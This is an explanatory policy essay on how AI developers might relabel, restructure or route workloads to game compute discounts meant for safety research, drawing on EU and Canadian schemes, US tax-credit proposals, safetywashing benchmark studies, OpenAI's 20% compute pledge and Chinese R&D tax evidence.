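# How AI developers might game purpose-based compute tiers through relabeling and restructuring

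## What purpose-based compute tiers are and how they could be gamed

A purpose-based compute tier is a price, tax treatment or class of access for computing power that depends on what the user does with it. For example, a government that wanted more AI safety research could make computing power cheaper for that research only. It could do the same for public science or early-stage research. The price gap is the difference in cost between the favoured tier and the ordinary one for the same computation. A wide gap gives a developer a reason to describe its projects, arrange its companies and place its workloads to qualify for the discount.

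*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) defines compute as the services, hardware and infrastructure that computation needs. In discussions of AI, the word mostly means the specialized chips in data centers. Training uses those chips to build or change a model, and inference uses them to run a finished model and produce answers. The same chip can do either job, and it can switch from a safety team's work to a product team's within a day.

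As of December 2026, no government is known to price frontier compute (the kind that trains and runs the most capable models) by purpose on a general schedule. Partial versions exist. Some public supercomputers are free for some kinds of work, a Canadian fund pays part of small firms' cloud bills, and tax credits have been proposed. Ordinary tax law also has similar cases, including the US rule that lets a company count rented computer time towards its research credit, and Meta's tax claim that its AI data centers are experiments.

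### Purpose, user, quantity and output

Most of these schemes depend only partly on purpose, and it helps to keep the other conditions apart from it.

Some tiers depend on who the user is. Canada's fund, for example, is open to companies with fewer than 500 full-time employees, which can be checked against payroll. Other tiers depend on how much compute the user requests. On the European supercomputers, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, a firm that wants up to 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) can use a "Fast Lane" and get approval within four working days, while a firm that wants more has to wait for a cut-off date. This threshold changes only the procedure, unlike a notch, which is a threshold where going slightly over changes the whole bill.

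A tier can also depend on whether results are published. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* invites any European organisation, including industrial companies, to apply for time for open-science research, meaning research whose results anyone can read. The check comes after the machine time has been used, but it is easy to see whether the results are public.

None of these facts establishes the purpose of an activity. A company with 40 employees can use its whole allowance on a commercial product. A training run can lead to a published paper even if its main result is a model that the company sells. To apply a purpose test, someone has to examine the activity itself or trust the applicant's account of it.

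### The public schemes

The closest legal equivalent to a purpose-based price list covers the supercomputers of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU, 35 participating states and some private members buy and run shared machines. The EU gets time on each machine in proportion to what it paid, up to half of the time on the largest. The EU's 2021 regulation on the undertaking sets the price of that time as follows.

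| User and activity | Price |
|---|---|
| Public-sector users | Free |
| Industrial users, for research and innovation that the Horizon Europe or Digital Europe programmes fund, or that holds their Seal of Excellence | Free |
| Small and medium-sized enterprises, for their own innovation, "where appropriate" | Free |
| Industrial users, for commercial purposes | Market price, pay per use, for at most 20% of the EU's time on each machine |

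A small company pays nothing to use the chips for "private innovation activities" but pays the market price to use the same chips for "commercial purposes". The articles that set these prices define neither phrase. A start-up that fine-tunes a model and serves it to paying customers in the same week has arguably done both.

Administrators have narrowed the problem by rationing computing time. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) gives industrial innovation up to 30% of the EU's time and AI for science up to 25%. A panel of experts picks the large industrial projects, while smaller ones get in first come, first served. The smaller projects get little time, since 50,000 GPU-hours is about two hours of a whole machine at the largest sites, which are expected to have about 25,000 AI processors each. EuroHPC JU's terms also require users to acknowledge the machine in their papers and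 file a report when their allocation ends. The 2021 regulation adds a certified audit, at each site, of running costs and users' access times. The audit of access times can establish how many hours a user took, but not what the hours were for.

The EU has also tried a condition based only on purpose. In the draft sent to ministers in May 2024, the Council of the European Union's amendment for AI start-ups opened the AI-optimised machines only to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values. Nearly all applicants would describe their own projects that way.

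The newest terms are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since January. It provides for AI gigafactories, sites large enough to take very large models from development to large-scale inference. The EU's computing time on them will be free for public bodies, EU-funded industrial research, and private innovation by small firms and "scale-ups", a term that the regulation's new definitions leave out. The EU may also give free time to projects that build open frontier models, which the winners must then make widely available, so this tier is defined by what a project produces. Gigafactories make the old ambiguity between innovating and selling matter more, because a site built for large-scale inference will host a lot of work that falls between the two.

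Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, by contrast, covers training, fine-tuning and inference for customers, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them. Funding depends instead on the size of the company, the location of the data center and the strength of the business plan. According to the *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, the federal innovation department, the fund pays two-thirds of a company's eligible bill for compute in Canada and, until the end of March 2027, half for compute abroad. Projects must have eligible costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million. The guide also has two rules against obvious gaming. A company may file only one application per business number, and it can't claim for its own compute if it or a subsidiary sells compute. The fund has up to C$300 million and stopped taking applications on July 31, 2025; ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* page still lists it as closed.

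The United States and India allocate compute mainly by type of user. Nagar and Eaves described the US National AI Research Resource in August 2025 as a pilot in which the government and 26 corporate and nonprofit partners offered compute to researchers, educators, students, nonprofits and some small businesses. They put its capacity at the equivalent of roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips and judged that too little for the country's researchers. IndiaAI, then at an early stage, was building a cloud marketplace for researchers, students and entrepreneurs.

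These schemes are far from offering a discount to frontier developers. Canada's pays at most about C$3.3 million per project. A firm that games a scheme of that size gains little by the standards of a leading lab, and the administrators can read every application.

### Two proposals to use the tax system

A tax credit could reach the large developers, and two American proposals would create one for safety. Both assume that developers underspend on safety because the public gets most of the benefit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page proposal from an advocacy group, cites OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of its compute to a new team for long-term safety. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and one of the team's leaders wrote when resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

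The group's remedy is a 25% tax credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. To claim it, a developer must spend more on such work than it did the year before, publish the findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of more capable models. The US Treasury and Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme, which would lapse after ten years. Eight research areas would qualify. Some are narrow, such as protection against adversarial attacks, but others, such as data privacy and "Human-AI Collaboration", could cover much of what any software company does to make its products pleasant to use and legally compliant.

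The 25% discount could be worth either 25% or about 5% of qualifying spending, depending on whether it works as a tax credit or an income exemption. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying spending. Haykel takes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, and treats it as income exempt from tax. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, the exemption saves $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would save the full $10 million. A larger discount would give developers more reason to stretch a claim.

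Haykel's arithmetic also creates a notch, because the 25% applies to all qualifying spending once the total exceeds last year's. A developer that spent $39.9 million last year gets nothing if it spends the same again. If it labels another $100,000 of spending as safety research, it gets $10 million, a quarter of the $40 million total. Paying the 25% only on the increase would make that last $100,000 worth $25,000 and remove most of the incentive to relabel spending to cross the threshold. The rule about last year's spending is meant to stop the credit from paying for work the developer would have done anyway (displacement), but it doesn't distinguish new research from relabeled old work.

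*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a broader plan that combines a credit for AI safety research with incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products. It would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. The abstract of an earlier draft, in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also included escalating tax penalties for developers who fail to comply. Taking benefits back matters for gaming because a developer whose products turn out to be unsafe would lose earlier benefits, which puts more at risk than a single disallowed claim. But this depends on the developer's conduct, so one with a good safety record could keep overstating its research.

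According to the summary of Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the draft recognizes the labelling problem, which it calls "safety-washing", and proposes to address it with the IRS's experience of judging research claims, detailed documentation and industry benchmarks.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

Suppose that developers did game such a tier. The government would lose money, but would anyone be less safe? A model of compute pricing gives a partial answer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider developers who race to build a powerful system. Each buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). The two produce:

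performance: p = B · Xₚ^β

safety: s = A · Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each task, and β and α measure how quickly results grow with compute. The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, and s is the probability that it doesn't cause a disaster, which would harm everyone.

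When the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if, and only if, θ is greater than α/β, and a lower price does so only if θ is less than α/β. This is because multiplying both kinds of compute by a factor c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If each developer then buys four times as much compute for both purposes, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by about 41% when θ is 0.5. When θ is 1.5, they worsen by about 29%, because the extra performance makes safety harder to achieve by more than the extra safety work can offset.

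Subsidising a single developer's compute can raise or lower safety. A large enough subsidy makes a safe outcome nearly certain, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can be careful without much risk of losing. This result assumes that developers value winning but not performance itself. A modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often lowers safety. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically at many parameter values, and they state that their claims are not strict mathematical results.

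In the model, each developer pays one price for all its compute. A purpose-based tier would set a low price for Xₛ and a higher one for Xₚ, which on its face is a better policy because it makes safety cheaper relative to performance. But the low price has to apply only to safety work, and Jensen and colleagues point to a moral hazard, since compute bought for one use can serve the other. If every developer can book all of its performance compute as safety compute, the two prices merge into one lower price, and the outcome again depends on the condition on θ. Where θ is above α/β, a tier that everyone games completely leaves the world less safe than no tier at all. Partial gaming would fall somewhere between this extreme and a tier that no one games. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the paper, Jensen judges that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit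 are probably much better than simple price changes.

### Relabeling, restructuring and routing

A developer can reach a cheaper tier without changing the computation in three main ways.

Relabeling means describing unchanged work differently so that it falls in the cheaper tier. For example, a developer might train its customer-service model to turn away abusive requests and record the run in its accounts as product quality. If a safety credit exists the next year, the developer could record an identical run as alignment research.

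Restructuring changes which legal entity owns, rents or runs the compute. A developer with 4,000 employees could move a research group of 300 into a new company. That company would be below a 500-employee limit like Canada's unless the rules also counted the parent's staff.

Routing means sending the workload through another entity, place or contract. For example, a developer might ask a university laboratory with free supercomputer time to run the developer's model evaluations as a "collaboration".

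None of the three is wrongful in itself. Whether any of them counts as gaming depends on what the tier was for. Under Canada's fund, a company that moves a C$3 million workload from a foreign data center to a Canadian one raises its subsidy from C$1.5 million to C$2 million. The company is routing work to get a discount, but the government set the two rates to encourage that.

A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on compute. A safety tier gives 40% off, and 5% of the developer's work, or $500 million, truly qualifies. (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe, so 5% is towards the generous end.) Reporting accurately would save the developer $200 million. Reporting 15% instead would save $600 million, a gain of $400 million. The gain is the discount rate times the extra spending reported, so with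 a 10% discount the same claim would gain $100 million.

The reported share could rise from 5% to 15% in several ways. The developer might move $1 billion of compute from products to safety research, which is the change of behaviour that the government meant to pay the additional $400 million for. Or the developer might read a loose definition generously, count every test that it runs on a product before release, and disclose that it has done so. This is lawful avoidance, and the fault lies mostly in the definition, but the public pays $400 million for research that was already happening. Or the developer might book $1 billion of ordinary training under safety project codes, knowing that the work doesn't qualify, which is false reporting.

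The claim form shows 15% in each case, but the costs to the developer are very different. The real change takes $1 billion of compute away from products that earn money, and the discount returns less than half of that. The generous reading takes some of lawyers' and accountants' time. False reporting costs about as little, plus whatever the developer expects to lose if somebody checks.

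## What counts as the purpose of a computation

A scheme that prices compute by purpose needs a rule for deciding what a job was for. "Purpose" can mean what the developer intended, what activity took place, what resulted, or who benefited, and a job's purpose often depends on which meaning the rule uses.

Suppose a developer's staff notice that its chatbot sometimes gives usable advice on making poisons. The developer spends $20 million on further training to stop this, using the same methods and code as for any other update. The new model refuses the dangerous questions. It also follows ordinary instructions better, so more companies buy it.

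This is a safety project if judged by its intention, because nobody would have started it without the poison problem. It is ordinary product training if judged by the activity involved. Its results are both commercial and safety-related, but the commercial ones are easier to measure because sales appear in the accounts and prevented poisonings do not. It benefits both the developer, which collects the revenue, and the public, which gets some protection it did not pay for. Officials could agree on all these facts and still defend a full discount, no discount or something in between.

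Each way of defining purpose also relies on different evidence. Intentions are recorded mostly in memos that the claimant writes, possibly with the discount in mind. Activities are recorded in job logs, though the same log can be consistent with several aims. Results are harder to fake, but they can appear years after the compute is billed. Establishing who benefited requires tracing where the model, paper or code went.

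### Work that serves safety and a product

Training from human feedback is an old example of a computation with two purposes. People compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) lists this training among the three pillars of OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The same training also makes chatbots pleasant enough to sell. The 25% credit proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation includes alignment among its eight research areas and has no rule for spending that also improves a product. A developer could therefore claim most of its human-feedback training as alignment research without making a false statement.

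Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can turn out to have other uses years later. Suppose a team spends $30 million in 2027 on a tool for detecting deception. In 2029, the company's training engineers use the tool to find data that teaches a model nothing, and they cut 10% from the cost of a $2 billion run. The $200 million saving is almost seven times what the research cost. The research was safety work in both intention and activity, but its results also made training cheaper. If the government reclaimed the discount whenever safety research proved useful elsewhere, developers would have a reason to keep their interpretability teams away from their training teams. It is probably better to let the discount stand, even though it sometimes subsidizes faster progress.

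The most expensive case is a large base model, meaning one trained on general data before anyone tunes it for a particular use. Safety researchers sometimes need a powerful model. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's long-term safety team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. So a developer could honestly train a $500 million model for safety research, see how good it is, and then sell it. Anyone who checked the original documents would find nothing wrong. The government could require the developer to repay the discount once it serves the model to customers. The rule would also have to cover distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Otherwise the developer could sell a distilled copy and keep the original in the laboratory.

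Safety tests on a product due for release are plainly safety work, but the developer runs them partly to get the product out. It would have run many of them anyway, so a discount would largely pay for testing that needed no subsidy. The case for paying for longer tests is stronger. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that OpenAI rushed its evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024 to keep its lead, and that a later internal analysis found the model exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion. A government could subsidise only the testing beyond a fixed minimum, though it would then have to set a minimum for each new kind of model.

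The newest difficulty is an AI system that does research itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a long-term safety team, gave the team's goal as a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". A system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably also run experiments on a model's capabilities. Companies already use AI for research. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) takes its figure from Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that safety used about 6% of its research and development compute during July 13–20, 2026, and AI-driven research about 12%. The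 two shares may overlap, because an AI agent can do safety research.

Such an agent might spend a morning testing whether a model deceives its users, find a fault in the shared training code, and fix it that afternoon, which speeds up every later run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes logs that would separate the testing from the fix. For each research job, the company would record which agent started it and which further jobs and agents the job started. But even if the logs were perfect, the safety work would still have led to the speed-up. The company also has to somehow divide the compute used to train the agent among everything the agent does.

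### Whether test scores can settle the matter

A government that distrusts stated intentions might instead reward results, measured with benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave strong reasons for caution in *Safetywashing*, whose title means presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They combined each model's 12 results into one capability score, using the weighting that made the models' scores differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking by capability. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings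 are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
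| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It holds good conversations | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | It resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not parrot the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer could have raised its scores on the first four in the table just by training a bigger model, so if a tier rewarded those scores, a developer would hardly need to relabel anything. Rewarding progress on the last two would have been safer, because those scores got worse as models became more capable, and a developer that improved them had probably worked specifically on doing so.

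A developer could also present a gain in accuracy as a gain in calibration by choosing a formula that mixes the two. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration in language models and found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so it can improve even when calibration does not.

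Ren and colleagues doubted that norms about the proper use of a benchmark would hold. Part of one bias test was presented as a control for the rest, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues traced safetywashing to three causes: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe their work in terms that grantmakers like. A compute discount would strengthen the last of these, with far more money at stake than in most grants.

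The most capable models in the study were in the class of Llama-3 70B, from 2024, and the correlations may be quite different for current ones. Ren and colleagues expected such drift and advised developers to recheck the benchmarks as training methods changed, so a statute with a fixed list of approved tests would become outdated. Their method also compares different models, while a tax examiner wants to know what one project added. A high correlation should make an examiner suspicious, but it isn't enough to decide the claim, because a new technique can make a given model safer even on a benchmark that tracks capability across models.

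More recent work mostly tries to classify the compute rather than the scores. It comes from a debate about "pacing", or slowing AI progress by limiting the compute companies may use to improve capabilities. A company under such a limit would want its work to count as something other than capabilities work, as would a company seeking a safety discount. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. In their example of a company's accounts, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 4% to other research. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

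In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than count capabilities work as harmless. They note that classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all their criteria, but would leave no separate room for safety research or for serving the public.

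If a discount followed the same philosophy, developers would pay full price for human-feedback training and for some genuine safety research. That seems a fair trade when the price gap is large, but when it is small, few developers would bother to cheat, and the lost safety research would matter more.

The overlap also affects how well a fixed quota for safety would work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator can set a constant safety share before anyone knows how productive the research will be. In the cases Gan tested, setting the share this early does little harm unless safety work also advances capability.

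### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's 2023 pledge to Superalignment, its long-term safety team, is the best-known attempt to reserve frontier compute for a purpose. OpenAI described the pledge in two ways in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would dedicate the 20% over four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", to which it expected many teams to contribute.

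OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so safety's share would shrink as the company's total grew. Suppose the secured compute was 100 units and the total doubled every year. If the pledge meant 20 units each year, safety would get 20% of the company's compute in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth, when the total would be 800 units. If it meant 20 units over all four years, or five a year, the share in the fourth year would be about 0.6%.

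Nobody seems to have told the team which reading was right. One of Kahn's sources said the company never set clear metrics, and that the promise could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The team received far less than any even split would have given it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its compute never came close to the promised level, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew later summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

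By the summer of 2024 the team no longer existed. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked OpenAI how it would deliver the 20%, or else what percentage it was actually devoting to safety research. According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to put 20% of its computing resources towards safety-related research over multiple years. Chief executive Sam Altman then described the commitment as covering "safety efforts across the entire company".

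That is a much wider category than the one in the announcement. In 2023 OpenAI had described Superalignment's work as additional to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. If those efforts count too, a company can get nearer to 20% without reallocating any compute. The later reading had some basis, because the 2023 wording left room for other teams working on superintelligence alignment, but that is narrower than every safety effort in the company. OpenAI had no discount to gain and was defending only its reputation. A developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would have more reason to prefer the broad reading, and a statute that offered money for "safety" without defining it would allow that reading.

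### Dividing the cost of one run

Accountants call a cost joint when one outlay produces two things. Sometimes the safety share of a joint cost is easy to identify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, described a new system that monitors OpenAI's riskiest work. If that work would cost $100 million without monitoring, the monitoring adds about $20 million.

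The cost of a training run can rarely be divided so neatly by purpose. Suppose a $500 million run produces a model for both safety research and sale, and the 40% discount from the earlier example still applies. The product alone would have cost $450 million, and a model good enough for the safety research alone would have cost $300 million. The safety research therefore added $50 million, the product added $200 million, and the remaining $250 million would have been needed for either one. Metering can't assign that $250 million to one purpose, because all of it served both.

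| Rule | Spending that qualifies | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | $0 | $0 |
| Primary purpose, if the product comes first | $0 | $0 |
| Primary purpose, if safety comes first | $500 million | $200 million |
| Proportional split, counting only what safety added | $50 million | $20 million |
| Proportional split, with the shared cost divided equally | $175 million | $70 million |
| Proportional split, by what each purpose would have cost alone | $200 million | $80 million |

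Under a sole-purpose test, the honest developer gets no discount, so it has a reason to split the run in two. It first trains a $300 million "research model" with no commercial plans on file, then spends $200 million turning that model into a product. The computation is the same, but the first stage now qualifies for a discount of $120 million. Requiring the developer to repay the discount if it sells the product would prevent this. A more serious fault is that the test excludes safety research on models that people will use.

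The primary-purpose test creates a notch in the discount, which jumps from nothing to $200 million if an official judges a run to be 51% safety rather than 49%. The developer will therefore look for whichever measure puts safety ahead, whether that is staff hours, the number of experiments or the order of aims in the project plan. It can also bundle other work with safety research. A genuine $260 million safety project qualifies for a $104 million discount, but if the developer adds $240 million of product training and presents the whole as one run, safety is still the larger part and the discount rises to $200 million.

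A proportional split has no threshold at which the discount jumps. Each qualifying percentage point of the run is worth $2 million, so the developer always has a reason to exaggerate a little. Its weakness is that it depends on the estimated costs of projects that never took place. If the developer says that the safety model alone would have cost $400 million, not $300 million, and the shared cost is divided equally, the qualifying amount rises by $50 million and the discount by $20 million. To dispute this, an auditor would have to estimate the cost of a hypothetical training run.

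Counting only what the safety work added is probably the least bad of these rules. It funds work that the product did not need, which is roughly what the public wants to fund, and it leaves less money in dispute. Developers can still abuse it, because they describe the product they would have made without the safety work and can make that product sound cheap and careless. The rule also underpays a developer that set out to do safety research and found a commercial use afterwards.

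### A sole-purpose test in EU law

The EU's AI Act already contains a sole-purpose test. It exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The test therefore covers both the intention during development and the actual use afterwards. A recital adds that any other system remains under the Act even if researchers use it.

*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* discusses several cases. A system that researchers build and use only in a laboratory is exempt, while a diagnostic system in routine patient care is not. The Act still covers a commercial tool even if a customer uses it only for research. The Act does not settle whether research has to be the sole purpose from the start, so it is unclear whether a system first built for practical use and later turned over entirely to research is exempt. The same problem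 arises in reverse when a developer trains a base model for research and then sells it.

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, criticised the exemption while the Act was still a proposal. According to Aalborg University's seminar notice *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), she objected that the proposal failed to acknowledge that modern research crosses disciplines and involves many public and private bodies. She asked whether firms would use the exemption for regulatory arbitrage, meaning that they would arrange their affairs to fall under the lighter rule.

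Later writers partly agree. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* acknowledges the risk, since EU law has no common definition of scientific research, but adds that an overly rigid reading could obstruct legitimate collaboration. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) puts the Act's scope first among the places where firms might practise "avoision", conduct that defeats a law's aim without quite breaking the law. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that researchers will wrongly assume they are exempt.

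A drafter of compute tiers could borrow the sole-purpose wording, but developers pay for compute months before anyone knows whether the model will go into commercial service. The government would have to charge the full price and refund part of it later, or grant the discount and be ready to reclaim it.

The Act also has a broader exemption for research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, though it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. This exemption is reasonable in a law mainly about products in use, but in a price schedule it would cover almost all training, because developers do that before release.

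## Relabeling ordinary spending as research: what the studies measured

Governments have subsidised business research through the tax system for decades, and economists have studied how firms respond. Their main difficulty is that relabeled spending and real research spending look the same on a tax return. If a company reports 20 million of research spending one year and 30 million the next, it may have hired researchers, or it may have relabeled some managers' salaries as research.

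Three kinds of evidence help to separate the two. If a tax break starts at a fixed level of research spending, firms that respond to it will crowd just above that level, a pattern that economists call bunching. Bunching establishes that firms are reacting to the tax break, but not how. A matching fall in another category of expense suggests relabeling, because a firm that hires researchers still has to pay its office staff. And if reported research rises while patents and productivity stay flat, much of the new research probably exists only on paper. (Random audits, which Britain's tax authority uses, get at the error rate more directly.)

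### A Chinese tax cut with a threshold

The most detailed measurement comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which studies InnoCom, a Chinese programme that taxes the profits of certified high-tech companies at 15%. The ordinary rate for Chinese-owned firms was 33% until 2008, when a reform set a single rate of 25% for Chinese-owned and foreign-owned firms. To qualify for InnoCom, a firm must spend more than a certain share of its sales on research. That share was 5% before the reform and has since been 3%, 4% or 6%, depending on the firm's size.

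Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan and a taxable profit of 100 million. If it reports 29 million yuan of research, just under the threshold of 3% of sales, it pays 25 million in tax. If it reports 30 million, it pays 15 million. At this notch, the last million yuan of reported research saves the firm 10 million yuan in tax, even if the firm spent that million on business travel rather than a laboratory.

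High-tech products also have to make up 60% of a firm's sales, 30% of its workers need a college degree, and it has to apply and go through a special audit. Firms can easily influence what counts as a high-tech product, and tax authorities find it hard to verify who works at a company, but meeting these conditions still costs something. Many firms just below the threshold never joined.

Chen and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011, and survey data for 2006 and 2007. Only about 8% of the firms reported any research. Those that did clustered at three thresholds, where research spending was 3%, 4% or 6% of sales, and each cluster appeared only in the size class that threshold applied to.

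Foreign-owned firms provided a further check. Before 2008 they already paid low tax rates, so they had little to gain from the programme, and the large ones showed no bunching. After the reform took away their low rates, the large ones began to bunch at 3%, the new threshold for large firms.

To estimate how much reported research the tax cut produced, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the firms well away from each threshold. They used the curve to estimate how many firms would have been at each level of research without the programme, to compare with the actual numbers.

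| Firm's annual sales | Research threshold (share of sales) | Rise in reported research near the threshold, 2011 | Fall in other administrative expenses at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

The last column shows the evidence of relabeling. Chinese accounting standards place research within administrative expenses, alongside office equipment, travel and the salaries of administrative staff. This makes it easy to relabel other administrative spending as research, and company executives and tax officials told the researchers that this was the most likely form of manipulation. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. For large firms, the drop equalled about a quarter of the research they needed to report. The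 researchers found no such drop when they tested each size class at the thresholds for the other two.

There is little sign that firms cheated in other ways. Hiding sales would have raised a firm's research share, but sales did not dip at the thresholds. Firms also did not inflate their sales to reach a size class with an easier threshold. Inventing expenses outright was difficult because the tax administration also had the invoices of the firms' suppliers. Firms relabeled spending where nobody outside the firm had a record of what the money was for.

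Administrative expenses may also have fallen for reasons other than relabeling. A firm that wants a tax cut may find real research in its books that it had never counted, or it may cut office costs to pay for research. Chen and colleagues tested this by assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and their other estimates barely changed. If most of the drop were real, the estimate of relabeling would presumably be much lower.

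### How they reached 24.2%

The drop at the threshold isn't an estimate of relabeling by itself, because firms that join the programme differ from firms that don't. So the researchers built a model of a firm's choice. Each firm compares two plans. It can do as much research as suits it and pay the ordinary tax, or it can report exactly the threshold amount and pay the lower tax. If it chooses the threshold, it also decides how much of the reported research will be real. Relabeling has an expected cost, which covers the chance of getting caught and the punishment:

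cost of relabeling = R · (e^(ηδ) − 1) ÷ η

R is reported research, δ is the share of it that the firm has relabeled, and η measures how quickly the cost rises with that share. The researchers simulated 30,000 firms and adjusted the model until the simulated firms resembled the real ones in research spending, productivity and the size of the drop in administrative expenses. They used data on large firms, which do more than 80% of the research.

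The estimated η was about 6.8, so relabeling is cheap in small amounts but becomes expensive as a firm does more of it. Once a firm has relabeled 24% of its reported research, relabeling another yuan costs about five times as much as relabeling the first. At 42%, it costs about 17 times as much.

On average, relabeling made up 24.2% of reported research. The firms varied widely, from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Those with few promising projects relabeled the most, because real research would have cost them more. (An earlier version of the study, which the researchers summarised on the economics site VoxEU, put relabeling at about 30% of the *increase* in reported research. That is a different quantity from a share of the total.)

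The same firms also increased their real research, by 16.4% for the median firm. One reason is that a lower tax rate lets a firm keep more of the profit from research. Another is that a firm that has a working laboratory and exaggerates a little is less likely to get caught than one with no laboratory. Productivity, meaning output for given inputs, also rose, and the model implies that doubling real research raises it by about 9%. A subsidy can therefore attract gaming and still achieve part of its purpose.

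If the 24.2% carried over to AI developers, the hypothetical developer from earlier, with $500 million of compute that truly qualifies and a 40% discount, would report about $660 million and gain $64 million from the exaggeration. At the ninetieth percentile, it would report about $867 million and gain $147 million. The threefold exaggeration in the original example would mean relabeling two-thirds of the reported total, well beyond what most Chinese firms did.

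But Chinese manufacturers had less spending to relabel than the hypothetical developer would. Administrative expenses at the median firm were 5.8% of sales, and only some of them could pass for research. The developer has $19 of other compute for every dollar of safety compute, all of it on the same kind of chips and much of it using the same methods. On the other hand, frontier developers are conspicuous, and a government could afford to audit all of them every year. It is hard to say which difference matters more, but the amount available to relabel probably does unless auditors can read job logs. Without the logs, compute use is harder to identify than an expense such as travel, which is named on the receipt.

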